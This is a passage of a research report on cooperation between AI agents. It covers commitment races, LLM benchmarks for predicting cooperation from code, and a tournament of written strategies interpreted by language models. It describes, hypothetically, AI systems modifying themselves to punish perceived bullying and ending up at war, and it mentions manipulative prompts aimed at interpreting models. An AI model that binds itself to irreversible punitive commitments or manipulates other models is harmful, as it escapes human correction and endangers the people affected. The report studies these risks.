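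Designers who calculate perfectly can still disagree about *p*. One who puts it at 60% will submit the text, and one who puts it at 40% will submit a FairBot. Each expects to average 2.2, but if they are paired, each gets 1. Better reasoning wouldn't help them, because they differ in their priors, the beliefs they hold before seeing any evidence about each other.

Clifton calls this kind of difficulty the prior selection problem. Game theorists usually assume that players who are uncertain about each other have a common prior. Clifton sees no reason to expect this of AI agents from different developers, particularly when an agent's "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network. Evidence might not make the agents' beliefs converge either. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* discusses cases where several models of another agent remain candidates,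 so an agent may settle on the wrong one.

In Clifton's worked example, one agent, the Threatener, demands resources from another, the Target, and threatens to do something terrible for both if the Target refuses. Some Threateners can bind themselves to carry out the threat and others can't, and the Target doesn't know which kind it faces. Suppose that the Target would lose 2 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. The Target should give in only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the Threatener has bound itself. The Target puts the chance at 10%, but the Threatener believes that the Target puts it at 30%. So the Threatener binds itself and makes the threat, the Target refuses, and both suffer the worst outcome. Clifton shows that if the two agents share a prior, the Threatener never carries out such a threat, because it doesn't make the threat when it expects a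 refusal.

One reader of Clifton's post objected that problems of this kind can arise only if the agents don't know who their partner is, and that the outcome should be fairly good if even one of them knows. The objection is promising in a program game, where each program reads the other. But the designers have to choose before the programs meet, so a rigid program can't change its rule in response to what it reads. An intent reader can still adapt, and it does well against a FairBot whose search it can satisfy. Two intent readers, however, may face the tie between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which reading alone doesn't break.

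Clifton hopes that developers will coordinate beforehand. They have an interest in avoiding disaster even if they disagree about what is fair, so they would probably reach some agreement if they had the chance. They could build a single agent together, or agree on which agents each of them will deploy. A less demanding option is to agree only on the procedures their agents will follow in the most dangerous encounters. Having agents average their reported estimates wouldn't be enough to settle differences in beliefs, because the Target would gain by understating its own. Clifton suggests that developers instead agree on a standard for measuring how well an estimate fits the evidence that both agents can see.

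The same remedy works for schemes, but only between designers who know they will deal with each other. An agent that serves many customers will meet programs by people its designer has never heard of, some written after the agent itself. Those cases require conventions. Capable people do converge on the same idea, as when Rubinstein and Tennenholtz, by Oesterheld's account, rediscovered CliqueBot after McAfee and Howard, but they don't converge on the same text. A convention to submit any of the four programs in Oesterheld's theorem would need much less precision, though somebody would still have to publicize it and settle details such as θ.

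### The advantage of committing first

The designers discussed so far wanted the same thing but failed to choose matching schemes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025) calls this miscoordination and distinguishes it from conflict, where agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ. Designers' goals can also conflict when they choose a scheme, because some schemes divide the gains from cooperation unequally.

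In the text described earlier, one player always cooperates and averages 1.8, while the other cooperates 60% of the time and averages 3.8. If a designer publishes this text early, takes the favourable part, and makes it impossible to withdraw, a later designer does better to accept and get 1.8 than to submit something else and get 1. If both designers wait, they agree on equal cooperation. If each commits to a text that favours itself before learning of the other's, the texts don't match and both programs defect. The table gives the payoffs, with the first designer's payoff first.

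| | Second designer waits | Second designer commits |
|---|---|---|
| **First designer waits** | 3, 3 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| **First designer commits** | 3.8, 1.8 | 1, 1 |

This has the structure of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Committing is the better choice if a designer thinks the other is less than 50% likely to commit. If each designer commits half the time, a quarter of all pairs end in mutual defection, and the average payoff is 2.4. The mismatch arises even though the designers understand each other's position completely, because committing early gives an advantage.

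Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes commitment races as a general danger for agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such agents give in to commitments that others have already made, so each wants to commit first. An agent is first if the other learns of its commitment while still deciding what to do, regardless of clock time. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and when they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

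Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents might not avoid the disaster, because foresight takes time and the race to commit punishes those who take it. All the agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each can gain by committing a little earlier, so they may commit before they are wise enough to do it well. He had a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. Software can bind itself more easily than people can, because it only has to alter its own code. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disaster is the default, and he labels his claims as weakly held.

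Another reply is that a capable agent needn't reward early commitments. Faced with the unequal text, it could accept slightly less than five times in seven and otherwise defect. The designer who made the demand would then average just under 3, less than for cooperating equally, and would have no reason to make it. This policy lowers the responding agent's own average to about 1.6, from the 1.8 it would get by always giving in. The loss is worthwhile if the policy deters others, but it deters only those who know of it before they commit. Against someone who has already committed, the agent takes the loss and gains nothing. The policy is therefore another commitment that has to be made known before the other side commits.

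*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), which uses "ASI" to mean artificial superintelligence, argued that an agent can easily resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other agent until it has made its own commitment. Four days after publishing the post, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and wrote that commitment races may remain a serious problem. The author still thought the proposed solution might help when both sides race and their demands overlap only slightly, by stopping the small overlap from escalating into disaster.

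In the Prisoner's Dilemma, committing early does harm only when the commitment demands an unequal share. Publishing a FairBot early is also a commitment, because a FairBot never accepts a payoff of 1.8 from a program that cooperates 60% of the time. A designer who arrives after the FairBot does best to submit a program that provably cooperates, and both designers then get 3. If the other designer has already committed to the 60% program, both get 1.

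## How well do current AI systems read cooperative purpose?

The arguments about intent reading have so far assumed that agents fully understand what they read. For most of the theory's history no machine came close to this, as the failed attempts at code analysis in the 2013 tournament showed. Language models can read both code and prose, and researchers have begun to test how well they can use either to predict whether another agent will cooperate.

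### Predicting cooperation from code

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces a benchmark called SPARC. It contains 239 programs from Axelrod, a Python library of strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players meet for many rounds and can react to each other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy, Tit for Tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. The programs are 23 to 278 lines long, with an average of 76.

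A language model reads a program and answers yes or no to whether that program would cooperate in all ten rounds if the model did. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner got the correct answers by running each program for ten rounds against one that always cooperates.

This is close to the most useful question for a behaviour reader in the one-shot game, which was whether the other program will cooperate if the reader does. It is much easier to answer here because the programs react to past moves and the opponent's moves are fixed in advance. The model can find the answer by tracing the code, without having to reason about a program that is reasoning about the model.

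A model might also recognise a famous strategy from its name or from a comment in the code, without following the logic. So Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested each program in its original form and in two altered versions. In the masked version, they deleted the comments and replaced the strategy's name with a neutral label. In the obfuscated version, a software tool also replaced the other names in the code, such as those of variables and functions, with meaningless strings. The tool left traces of the original strategy name in about 2% of the programs.

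The table gives the share of correct answers for seven of the twelve models. The first two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked the others either to answer at once or to think step by step first.

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
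| Kimi K2, step by step | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Small, step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on each version but still misjudged about 30 of the 239 original programs. Thinking first helped the weaker models a lot. Mistral Small went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code, and all ten models that could be tested with and without thinking improved. Removing the names mattered much less. The best models lost a few points at most on the obfuscated code, while some small ones lost ten or more. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, fell from 82.2% to 68.9%.

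An accuracy of 88% is less impressive given that random guessing would average 50%. A model that always answered "yes" would score the share of programs that are cooperative, which could be well above half. Still, step-by-step thinking raised accuracy and obfuscation lowered it only slightly, which is hard to explain unless the stronger models were following the code.

The models did significantly worse on the 85 programs that make some of their choices at random. This may be partly because of how the programs were labeled. A program that cooperates with probability 0.9 in each round has only about a 35% chance of getting through ten rounds without defecting. If its label comes from a single match, the label depends on chance, and even a model that fully understands the code can do no better than answer "no", which will be wrong about a third of the time.

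All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and there appear to be no published SPARC results for 2026 models. Newer models are probably better at tracing code, so these figures are probably a lower bound on what current systems can do.

### Cooperative behaviour without cooperative intent

The SPARC label records only how a program behaves towards one opponent, so a program with a cooperative purpose can be labelled uncooperative, or vice versa. The programs in the next table are illustrations, chosen because their purposes are obvious.

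| Program | Moves against a constant cooperator | SPARC's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | ten cooperations | yes |
| Tit for Tat | ten cooperations | yes |
| Cooperates for ten rounds, then always defects | ten cooperations | yes |
| Defects once, then plays Tit for Tat | one defection, nine cooperations | no |
| Cooperates only with opponents that retaliate | some defections | no |

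The third program, a patient exploiter, gets the same label as Tit for Tat, and the fourth, a cautious reciprocator, gets the same label as a program that always defects. The last follows the principle of PrudentBot, which is designed to defect against programs that always cooperate, so SPARC's test would label one of the best-known cooperative designs in the literature as uncooperative.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude from the scores that if an agent can reliably infer that an opponent's code is conditionally cooperative, it can decide to reciprocate. But the label doesn't separate conditional cooperators from unconditional ones, since both cooperate for ten rounds with a constant cooperator. To tell them apart, the benchmark would need at least one more opponent, such as a constant defector.

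Deleting names and comments barely affected the strongest models' performance, which suggests that they weren't relying on superficial cues. But names and comments are also where a programmer usually states what a program is for. The models did well without them because they could work out the answer from the logic, without forming any view about purpose. SPARC is therefore good evidence that language models can competently read the behaviour of short programs, but it provides almost no evidence on whether they can read purpose.

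### Programs that language models write for each other

In a smaller experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tried to avoid the extra-space problem by asking two instances of DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that would cooperate if the opponent's code looked similar enough to their own. The programs were to judge similarity with tools such as keyword searches instead of an exact comparison. The instances could not consult each other. Their programs then played 20 rounds against each other, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times.

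The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated 305 times out of 306. These figures imply that they cooperated in only 37 of the remaining 94 moves, which were opening moves or followed at least one defection. Cooperation was very stable once a pair reached it, and most losses came from pairs that had trouble reaching it.

Two independently written CliqueBots would have cooperated in none of those moves, but two programs that ignored each other's code and played Tit for Tat would have cooperated in all of them. The instructions suggested that a program consider cooperating at first, and offered Tit for Tat as a fallback if its analysis of the opponent's code was inconclusive. The result therefore doesn't show that the similarity tests produced the cooperation, and the tests may have reduced it. The same model also wrote both programs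 from the same instructions, so they had more in common than programs written by two strangers.

A longer experiment shows when language models choose to read each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents, all running on Kimi K2, play ten matches of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Before each match, an agent could study its opponent's previous program and then write a new program of its own, which could read the opponent's current code during the match. Some agents aimed only to score as highly as possible, others aimed to do so cooperatively, and a third group was allowed to deceive.

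The programs relied on their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. But the agents usually still considered the opponent's previous program when writing a new one. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classed only 9.9% of the later programs as developed without reference to it. Both findings also cover a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and most ended up as variants of Tit for Tat.

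So the models read their opponents' code before play, then submitted fairly rigid programs that responded to the opponent's moves. This is sensible in a repeated game, where a few rounds of play reveal as much about an opponent as its code does. In the one-shot game there are no earlier moves to respond to, so a program can't cooperate conditionally unless it reads its opponent's code.

### A game played with written strategies

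*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, an August 2026 preprint by Michael Glass, goes further by replacing programs with plain-language descriptions of strategies. Glass reasons that a practical competitor in a program game would now send its opponent's code to an AI system and act on the system's summary, so the players might as well submit descriptions themselves. He adds that such descriptions are closer to what one agent usually knows about another. People rarely have an organisation's source code, but they can investigate the organisation and describe how it makes decisions.

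In the ordinary dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other, the recipient, has no say. Glass's dictator can either share, which gives each player 30, or take, which gives the dictator 60 and the recipient nothing. The dictator sees the recipient's written strategy before deciding. Every strategy plays every other strategy in both roles, and also plays a copy of itself.

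Glass converts each amount *v* into a payoff of ln(1 + *v*), the natural logarithm, so additional money is worth less to a player who already has a lot. A player who receives 30 gets a payoff of about 3.43, and one who receives 60 gets about 4.11. Adding each player's payoffs from both roles gives the following totals for each pair, with the row player's total first.

| | Other shares | Other takes |
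|---|---|---|
| **Shares** | 6.87, 6.87 | 3.43, 7.55 |
| **Takes** | 7.55, 3.43 | 4.11, 4.11 |

The four payoffs are ranked in the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a player earns more by taking, whatever the other player does. The temptation to take is weaker, however. Sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used elsewhere in this report, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 or 2 and raises the other's by 3 or 4.

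A language model makes every decision. In the main tournament, this was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its prompt contained the rules and both the dictator's and the recipient's strategies, with an instruction to follow only the dictator's. The model has to work out what the dictator's strategy implies for this particular recipient.

The tournament had nine strategies, which together come to only about 500 words. Their rules are paraphrased below.

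| Strategy | Shares with |
|---|---|
| Generous | everyone |
| Selfish | no one |
| Intelligence | strategies whose decisions depend in a non-trivial way on the recipient |
| Anti-exploiter | strategies that aim to share with more than their own copies and seem kind or cooperative |
| Universalizability | strategies whose copies would share with each other |
| Conditional cooperator | strategies that share with reciprocators and refuse non-reciprocators, with doubtful cases accepted |
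| Mirror | strategies that would share with Mirror |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperative strategies that don't also share with selfish ones |
| Chivalry | strategies that would share with Generous |

Apart from Generous and Selfish, these are all conditional cooperators in the sense used here, and each applies a different test. Mirror is a behaviour reader, since it tests only what the other strategy would do to it. Anti-exploiter comes closest in the tournament to a purpose reader, because it checks whether a strategy is meant to be cooperative. If the interpreter were misled by differences in wording and method, these seven strategies would mostly not share with one another.

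### Thirty-five decisions out of forty-two

Each of the seven conditional strategies can be the dictator against the other six, which gives 42 ordered pairings. In Glass's published decision table, the dictator shares in 35 of them, and all seven strategies share with their own copies. Of the 21 pairs of different strategies, 15 share both ways. In five pairs only one side shares, and in one pair both sides take.

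All seven refusals come from Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, the two strategies whose rules depend on how the recipient treats third parties. The other five strategies share with each other in all 20 pairings. Their tests have no wording in common and several look for different things, so this is strong evidence that scheme mismatch is far from inevitable when the agent applying the tests can interpret what it reads. In two of the 20 pairings, Anti-exploiter also directly judges the purpose of strategies that state no kindness at all, Intelligence and Mirror.

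The interpreter was also consistent. Three of the rules can be checked against other decisions recorded in the tournament. Mirror should share with exactly those strategies that shared with it, Universalizability with those that shared with their own copies, and Chivalry with those that shared with Generous. The model decided each pairing in response to a separate prompt, yet all 27 decisions under these rules fit the rest of the table. A careless interpreter would not have passed this check, though the same model made both sets of decisions and could have made the same mistake twice.

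Glass then gave the same 81 pairings to two other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, reached the same decision as Opus in 79 of them, and Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, in 78. The two newer models agreed with each other in 76. Eight of the decisions counted as Fable 5's came from a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a cybersecurity safety filter wrongly blocked the text of Chivalry.

These percentages make the models look somewhat better than they are, because 25 of the 81 decisions are very easy. Generous always shares, Selfish always takes, and all seven conditional strategies take from Selfish. The five disputed decisions are all among the 42 pairings between different conditional strategies. They include whether Intelligence counts as a reciprocator, and whether Anti-exploiter and Universalizability are so generous that the coalition should refuse them. Opus decided to share in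 two of the disputed cases and to take in three, so the count of 35 would have stayed between 33 and 38 whichever of the three models had run the tournament.

Interpretation also changes which failures designers have to worry about. FairBot could fail for lack of a proof. A language model can cope with paraphrase but will sometimes misread a strategy. In this game, a strategy that an interpreter wrongly classes as uncooperative loses 3.43, while a dictator that wrongly shares loses only 0.68, so designers have good reason to write strategies that are easy to understand.

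Accurate reading didn't make purpose the best basis for a decision. Mirror won the tournament with 59.06, while Anti-exploiter scored 55.62. The gap is exactly one share, because both strategies shared with Cooperation coalition, which shared with Mirror but took from Anti-exploiter. This loss shows the weakness of the purpose reader, although it was much smaller than the one CliqueBot can inflict.

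### How a model settled a tie

The tie between two behaviour readers also arises when Mirror meets a copy of itself, since the two would satisfy the rule either by both sharing or by both taking. Glass published the full transcript of a closely related pairing, with Mirror as dictator and Universalizability as recipient.

Opus 4.6 began by asking, as Mirror does, whether Universalizability would share if the roles were reversed. To decide, Universalizability would imagine a population made up entirely of copies of Mirror, so Opus 4.6 had to work out whether two copies of Mirror share with each other. Each copy would ask what the other would do, without end.

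The model noticed the recursion and resolved it in favour of sharing. It argued that the situation is symmetric and has no built-in bias towards taking, that Mirror is "cooperative in nature", and that reciprocal strategies such as Tit for Tat cooperate when they meet. It concluded that copies of Mirror would share, so Universalizability would share with Mirror, and so Mirror should share with Universalizability.

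Glass accepts that logic alone doesn't force this answer, but he thinks the intent of the strategy's author probably makes it correct. A rule that promises to treat others as they would treat you belongs to a tradition whose standard example, Tit for Tat, is never the first to defect. If Mirror's recursion ended in mutual taking, Mirror would punish the opponents it was written to reward. On this account, the model read the rule as a sensible reader would read an ambiguous clause in a contract, choosing the meaning that fits its evident purpose.

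The model's reasons support this account only in part. The argument from symmetry proves nothing, because a symmetric situation has no built-in bias towards sharing either. The comparison with Tit for Tat is also weak. Tit for Tat cooperates with its copy because it is programmed to cooperate in the first round, and Mirror has no first round. Only the remark that Mirror is cooperative in nature is about its purpose. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reliably show what produced its answer, and training on texts in which reciprocators cooperate could have led to the same decision.

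A reworded strategy would help separate these explanations. "Take if and only if the recipient would take from you" is logically the same rule as Mirror's but sounds much less friendly. An interpreter that follows only the logic has no reason to treat the two differently, but one that relies on the author's apparent attitude might. Glass's nine strategies don't include a reworded version of this kind.

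Glass suggests that some strategies, such as Universalizability and Chivalry, avoid the recursion by design. This is right for Chivalry. When it meets its own copy, it has to work out how that copy would treat Generous. The copy would adopt Generous's rule, which is to share, so the recursion ends there. Universalizability replaces the encounter with one between two copies of the recipient, which settles the matter only if the recipient's rule does. Against Mirror, the transcript shows that the recursion returns one step later and that the model had to settle it.

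None of the five disputed decisions involves Mirror, so all three models made the same decision in every pairing that includes it, even Mirror against its copy. This is the most encouraging result in the experiment for intent reading, because two readers that break ties differently can end up with mutual defection or worse, and here models from two companies broke the same ties the same way. Part of the reason may be that they had probably learned from many of the same books and web pages. Agreement that comes from similar training is as useful for coordination as any other agreement, but similar training would not help with an agent trained in a very different way.

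### Interpreters and players

The models' task helps explain their agreement. As an interpreter, Opus 4.6 gained nothing whether Mirror got 3.43 or 4.11, and the prompt told it to follow the dictator's strategy whatever the result. The strategy's writer had already decided to reciprocate, and the model only had to carry out that decision. A model acting for itself or its owner would have to understand the other strategy and also choose to cooperate.

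Glass cites a benchmark in which models that reason better defect more readily in one-shot games, and suggests that this depends as much on what the models can see as on the models themselves. He argues that the same reasoning that leads a model to defect against an opponent it can't read leads it to cooperate conditionally once it can read the opponent's policy. His own experiment can't establish this, because his models never had the option of defecting on their own account. Each model also decided for both sides of a pairing, so both sides always applied the same judgement.

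The closest evidence on recent models as players comes from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Without further information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and asked for ten decisions at each of eleven levels.

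Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but went back to defecting as similarity rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

The models' written reasoning shows where some of these differences come from. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence, so it defected even at 100% similarity. Others treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, but they made different assumptions about what that player would do otherwise. Most often they assumed it would defect. With a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, cooperating is then worthwhile at any similarity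 above one-third. In a few cases they assumed the other player would do the opposite of whatever they did, which raises the threshold to five-sevenths, or about 71%. Two models with the same information and the same goal can thus reach different decisions because they make different assumptions about the other player.

Nearly all the reasoning was self-interested. In a model's classification of the written justifications, players treated their own payoff as important at every level of similarity and rarely showed concern for the total payoff. The superrationality argument became more common as the similarity score increased, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. This suggests that many current models will cooperate for selfish reasons if they believe their choices are linked to the other player's.

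A similarity score measures how often two agents act alike but not the purpose of either, so it is only loosely related to intent. A later part of the experiment came closer to intent by having the models read each other's answers and chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning behind those answers, and judge the similarity themselves. Their cooperation was then significantly more consistent than with scores calculated in advance.

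This is not evidence that the models read one another perceptively. When judging for themselves, they systematically rated one another as highly similar. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise, and three of the nine models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A model that rates almost every agent as similar to itself will cooperate well with other cooperators but has little protection against agents that don't cooperate.

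### How far the results carry

Glass's tournament also depended on honest texts. When he announced the game in an earlier online post, also titled *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, a commenter predicted that it would become a contest of adversarial prompt-writing, won by a text that manipulates any language model that reads it, whatever the opponent's strategy says. Glass replied that he reviews the strategies by hand and rejects clear attempts at manipulation. That is reasonable for a tournament, but two agents that meet without an organiser have no one to screen their texts.

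Each strategy's text also matched its behavior, because the interpreter applied the text as written. A strategy described as reciprocating could not take instead. SPARC makes the same assumption, since the program a model reads is the one that runs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that perfect transparency may overstate what agents would know about each other outside an experiment.

The pool was also small and somewhat selective. Glass describes the nine strategies as archetypes, and the tournament's rules forbid secret handshakes, code words that members of a clique use to recognise each other, which excludes the prose equivalent of CliqueBot. The figure of 35 out of 42 therefore describes how these seven strategies fit together, and a pool with more handshakes or more second-order norms would give a lower figure. The strategies also were not written by nine strangers with real interests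 at stake, which is when mismatches matter most.

The two main sources have also had different amounts of checking. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. Glass's paper is a single-author preprint. He used Claude to draft much of the text and to write the analysis code, and reports that he reviewed every passage. He checked the numerical results against formulas where these exist and released the transcripts of every decision. The count of 35 can be derived from his published table alone, but the reliability of the decisions in that table rests on three models, two of them made by the same company.

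## Can agents understand each other's purpose and still refuse to cooperate?

Reading intent better prevents a mismatch only if the agents would otherwise have misunderstood each other. Sometimes each agent understands the other's rule and objects to it. In the tournament of written strategies in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry were the only pair of conditional cooperators that took from each other, and the language model that applied them had misread neither.

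### Who deserves punishment

Both strategies address a problem that simpler conditional cooperators don't solve. Once defectors have died out, Generous, the strategy that shares with everyone, earns exactly as much as a conditional cooperator, so nothing stops it from spreading. But any defector that appears later gains 3.43 from each Generous player, so defectors can easily invade a population with many Generous players.

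Cooperation coalition and Chivalry deal with this through second-order norms, which are rules for treating agents according to how they treat third parties. Cooperation coalition penalizes agents that are generous to defectors, and Chivalry penalizes agents that exploit generous ones. The table shows what each does as dictator against the other seven strategies.

| Recipient | Cooperation coalition | Chivalry |
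|---|---|---|
| Mirror | shares | shares |
| Conditional cooperator | shares | takes |
| Anti-exploiter | takes | shares |
| Universalizability | takes | shares |
| Generous | takes | shares |
| Intelligence | takes | takes |
| Selfish | takes | takes |

When Chivalry is the dictator and Cooperation coalition the recipient, Chivalry checks how the coalition would treat a player that always shares. The coalition's text instructs it to take from any such player, so Chivalry takes from the coalition.

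When the roles are reversed, the coalition takes instead of sharing, because its text defines any strategy that won't share with the coalition as selfish, and Chivalry won't. The coalition would probably have taken anyway, because under its text it is also wrong to share without checking whether the recipient would share with conditional cooperators, and Chivalry checks only how the recipient would treat an unconditional cooperator.

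Both decisions follow from the texts, and all three models that judged the tournament agreed on them. Both strategies reward cooperators and punish Selfish, and they differ only in what a cooperator owes to someone like Generous. The coalition is bullying the innocent by Chivalry's rule, and Chivalry is refusing to share with a cooperator by the coalition's.

A definition based on behaviour does not settle who is right. Glass defines an exploiter as a strategy that takes from an opponent that shares with it. By that definition, the coalition and Selfish both exploit Generous, although the coalition does so to discourage a kind of generosity that helps defectors. Someone who knows this purpose can tell the two cases apart, but Chivalry's author may know it and still think Generous has done nothing to deserve the loss.

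Research on reputation has dealt with a similar problem by making some punishment legitimate. In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms that keep cooperation stable when players know each other's reputations, and found eight. Under all of them, a player with a good reputation keeps it after refusing to help someone with a bad one. Glass points out that each of these norms works when a whole population holds it, whereas in his game every strategy has its own norm. Players who disagree about who is bad can still feud, even if they all accept punishing the bad.

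### What the feud costs

With a prize of 60 in each round, two strategies that share with each other get a combined 13.74 over the two rounds, and two that take from each other get a combined 8.22. Taking from each other therefore gets a pair about 5.51 less, a 40% reduction.

If the coalition's author cared only about the score, exploiting Generous was a mistake. Taking from Generous earned the coalition 0.68 but led Chivalry to withhold 3.43. Glass shows that exploiting unconditional cooperators raises the score only if there are more than about five of them for every strategy like Chivalry, and the tournament had one of each. If the coalition had shared with both Generous and Chivalry, it would have gained about 2.08 overall and won the tournament instead of finishing 0.05 behind Mirror.

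An author who adopted the norm only to score well would therefore drop it after seeing the pool. An author who understands Chivalry might still keep the norm, because they expect to meet many players like Generous or because they think generosity to defectors is wrong.

Glass also asked which norm would prevail if successful strategies became more common. In his model, a strategy's share of the population rises steeply with its average payoff. Under the strongest selection he illustrates, a payoff advantage of 0.15 makes a strategy about 20 times as common as its rival. He started the model from 2,000 random mixtures of the nine strategies, and every run ended in one of two populations.

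| | Enforcement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of starting mixtures** | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| **Main strategies** | Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, a third each | Mirror 30%, Chivalry 19%, and Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous 17% each |
| **What happens to Generous** | dies out | survives |
| **What happens to the losing norm** | Chivalry nearly disappears | Cooperation coalition falls to 0.8% |

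The two norms conflict even though they lead to almost equally good outcomes. The main strategies in each population all share with one another, so both populations come close to the highest possible welfare. The protection population falls 0.3% short, or about 0.04 per encounter, because the coalition's last few members still feud with Chivalry and take from the three more generous strategies. A single meeting between the coalition and Chivalry wastes as much welfare as about 130 average encounters in the protection population.

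Which norm prevails depends mostly on which is more common at the start. Chivalry prevails only if its initial share exceeds roughly 1.3 times the coalition's plus 10 percentage points. The coalition has the advantage in an even mixture because it can take from four strategies that share with it, while Chivalry can take from only two.

The protection outcome also disappears if the prize is below about 26, or if about 11% of the strategies' authors care about everyone's total payoff instead of their own. Both percentages in the table depend on Glass's choice of nine strategies, so we can't infer from them how often either norm would win elsewhere.

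More generally, two populations can each cooperate almost perfectly among themselves by norms that clash. Glass didn't mix his two populations, but his decision table shows that if a random member of one met a random member of the other, about a fifth of their decisions would be to take, which would waste about 8% of the attainable welfare. Clifton described the same danger for two AI teams that each train agents to be fair by their own standard. Glass's agents can also read each other's rules, and the losses would still occur.

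Glass notes that his game exaggerates the losses from such disagreements, because a dictator can only share equally or take everything. If a dictator could choose any split, it could express mild disapproval with little loss and save severe punishment for real defectors. He estimates that this would shrink the losses by more than a factor of ten.

Suppose each dictator kept 40 and gave 20. The recipient would lose about 0.39 compared with an equal split, and the loss from the feud would fall from 5.51 to 0.22. But a lighter punishment deters less, and the strategies would need to treat a disagreement about norms differently from defection. The coalition's text instead puts every strategy that refuses to share with it in the same category as Selfish.

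### Cooperators who want different deals

Two agents that don't disagree about third parties can still fail to cooperate because they want different deals. The Prisoner's Dilemma mostly hides this problem, because mutual cooperation, with a payoff of 3 each, is the obvious fair outcome. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games without such an obvious answer. It defines a bargaining problem as a game with several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

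Their simplest example is a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two people each choose a concert, and both get nothing unless they choose the same one.

| | Second chooses Bach | Second chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Three well-known standards of fairness give different answers. The utilitarian standard maximizes the total payoff, so it selects Bach, where the total is 5 instead of 4. The egalitarian standard maximizes the lowest payoff, so it selects Stravinsky, where that is 2 instead of 1. The Nash standard maximizes the product of the two payoffs, so it selects a fair coin flip that both players can see. The coin flip gives them average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, for a product of 4.5, while either concert alone gives a product of 4.

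All three standards are impartial, so they would give the same answer if the players swapped places. If one efficient equilibrium gave the players 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, no impartial standard would choose the second, and a player who insisted on it would be greedy. But in the concert game, one designer can sincerely build an agent that follows the utilitarian standard while another builds one that follows the egalitarian standard. The first agent goes to Bach, the second to Stravinsky, and both get 0.

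Stastny and colleagues tested how often this happens with trained agents, using two learning methods known to produce cooperation. One makes each agent account for how its moves change what the other learns. The other trains an agent to follow a chosen standard of fairness and punish partners that depart from it. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, agents trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In two games with asymmetric bargaining problems, they did slightly worse with partners trained on the same standard and much worse with partners trained on a different one.

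One of these games was a variant of the coin game in which players could collect some coins only by moving onto them together. Doing so maximized the total payoff but benefited one player more, so fairness could mean letting the other player sometimes take a coin alone. Some agents punished this as defection, although their partner was following an impartial standard. Cooperation coalition makes a similar mistake when it groups Chivalry with Selfish.

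A current language model that could read its partner's standard would be much less likely to mistake it for defection than the agents in these experiments, which were small and learned from behaviour. In the concert game, an agent that sees its partner is fixed on Stravinsky can also go along and get 2 instead of 0. But an agent that recognises its partner's standard still has to decide whether to accept it.

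Stastny and colleagues tested an agent with a list of acceptable standards. If its partner seems to be following a different standard on the list, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. This approach raised cooperation substantially, and in the concert game coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common.

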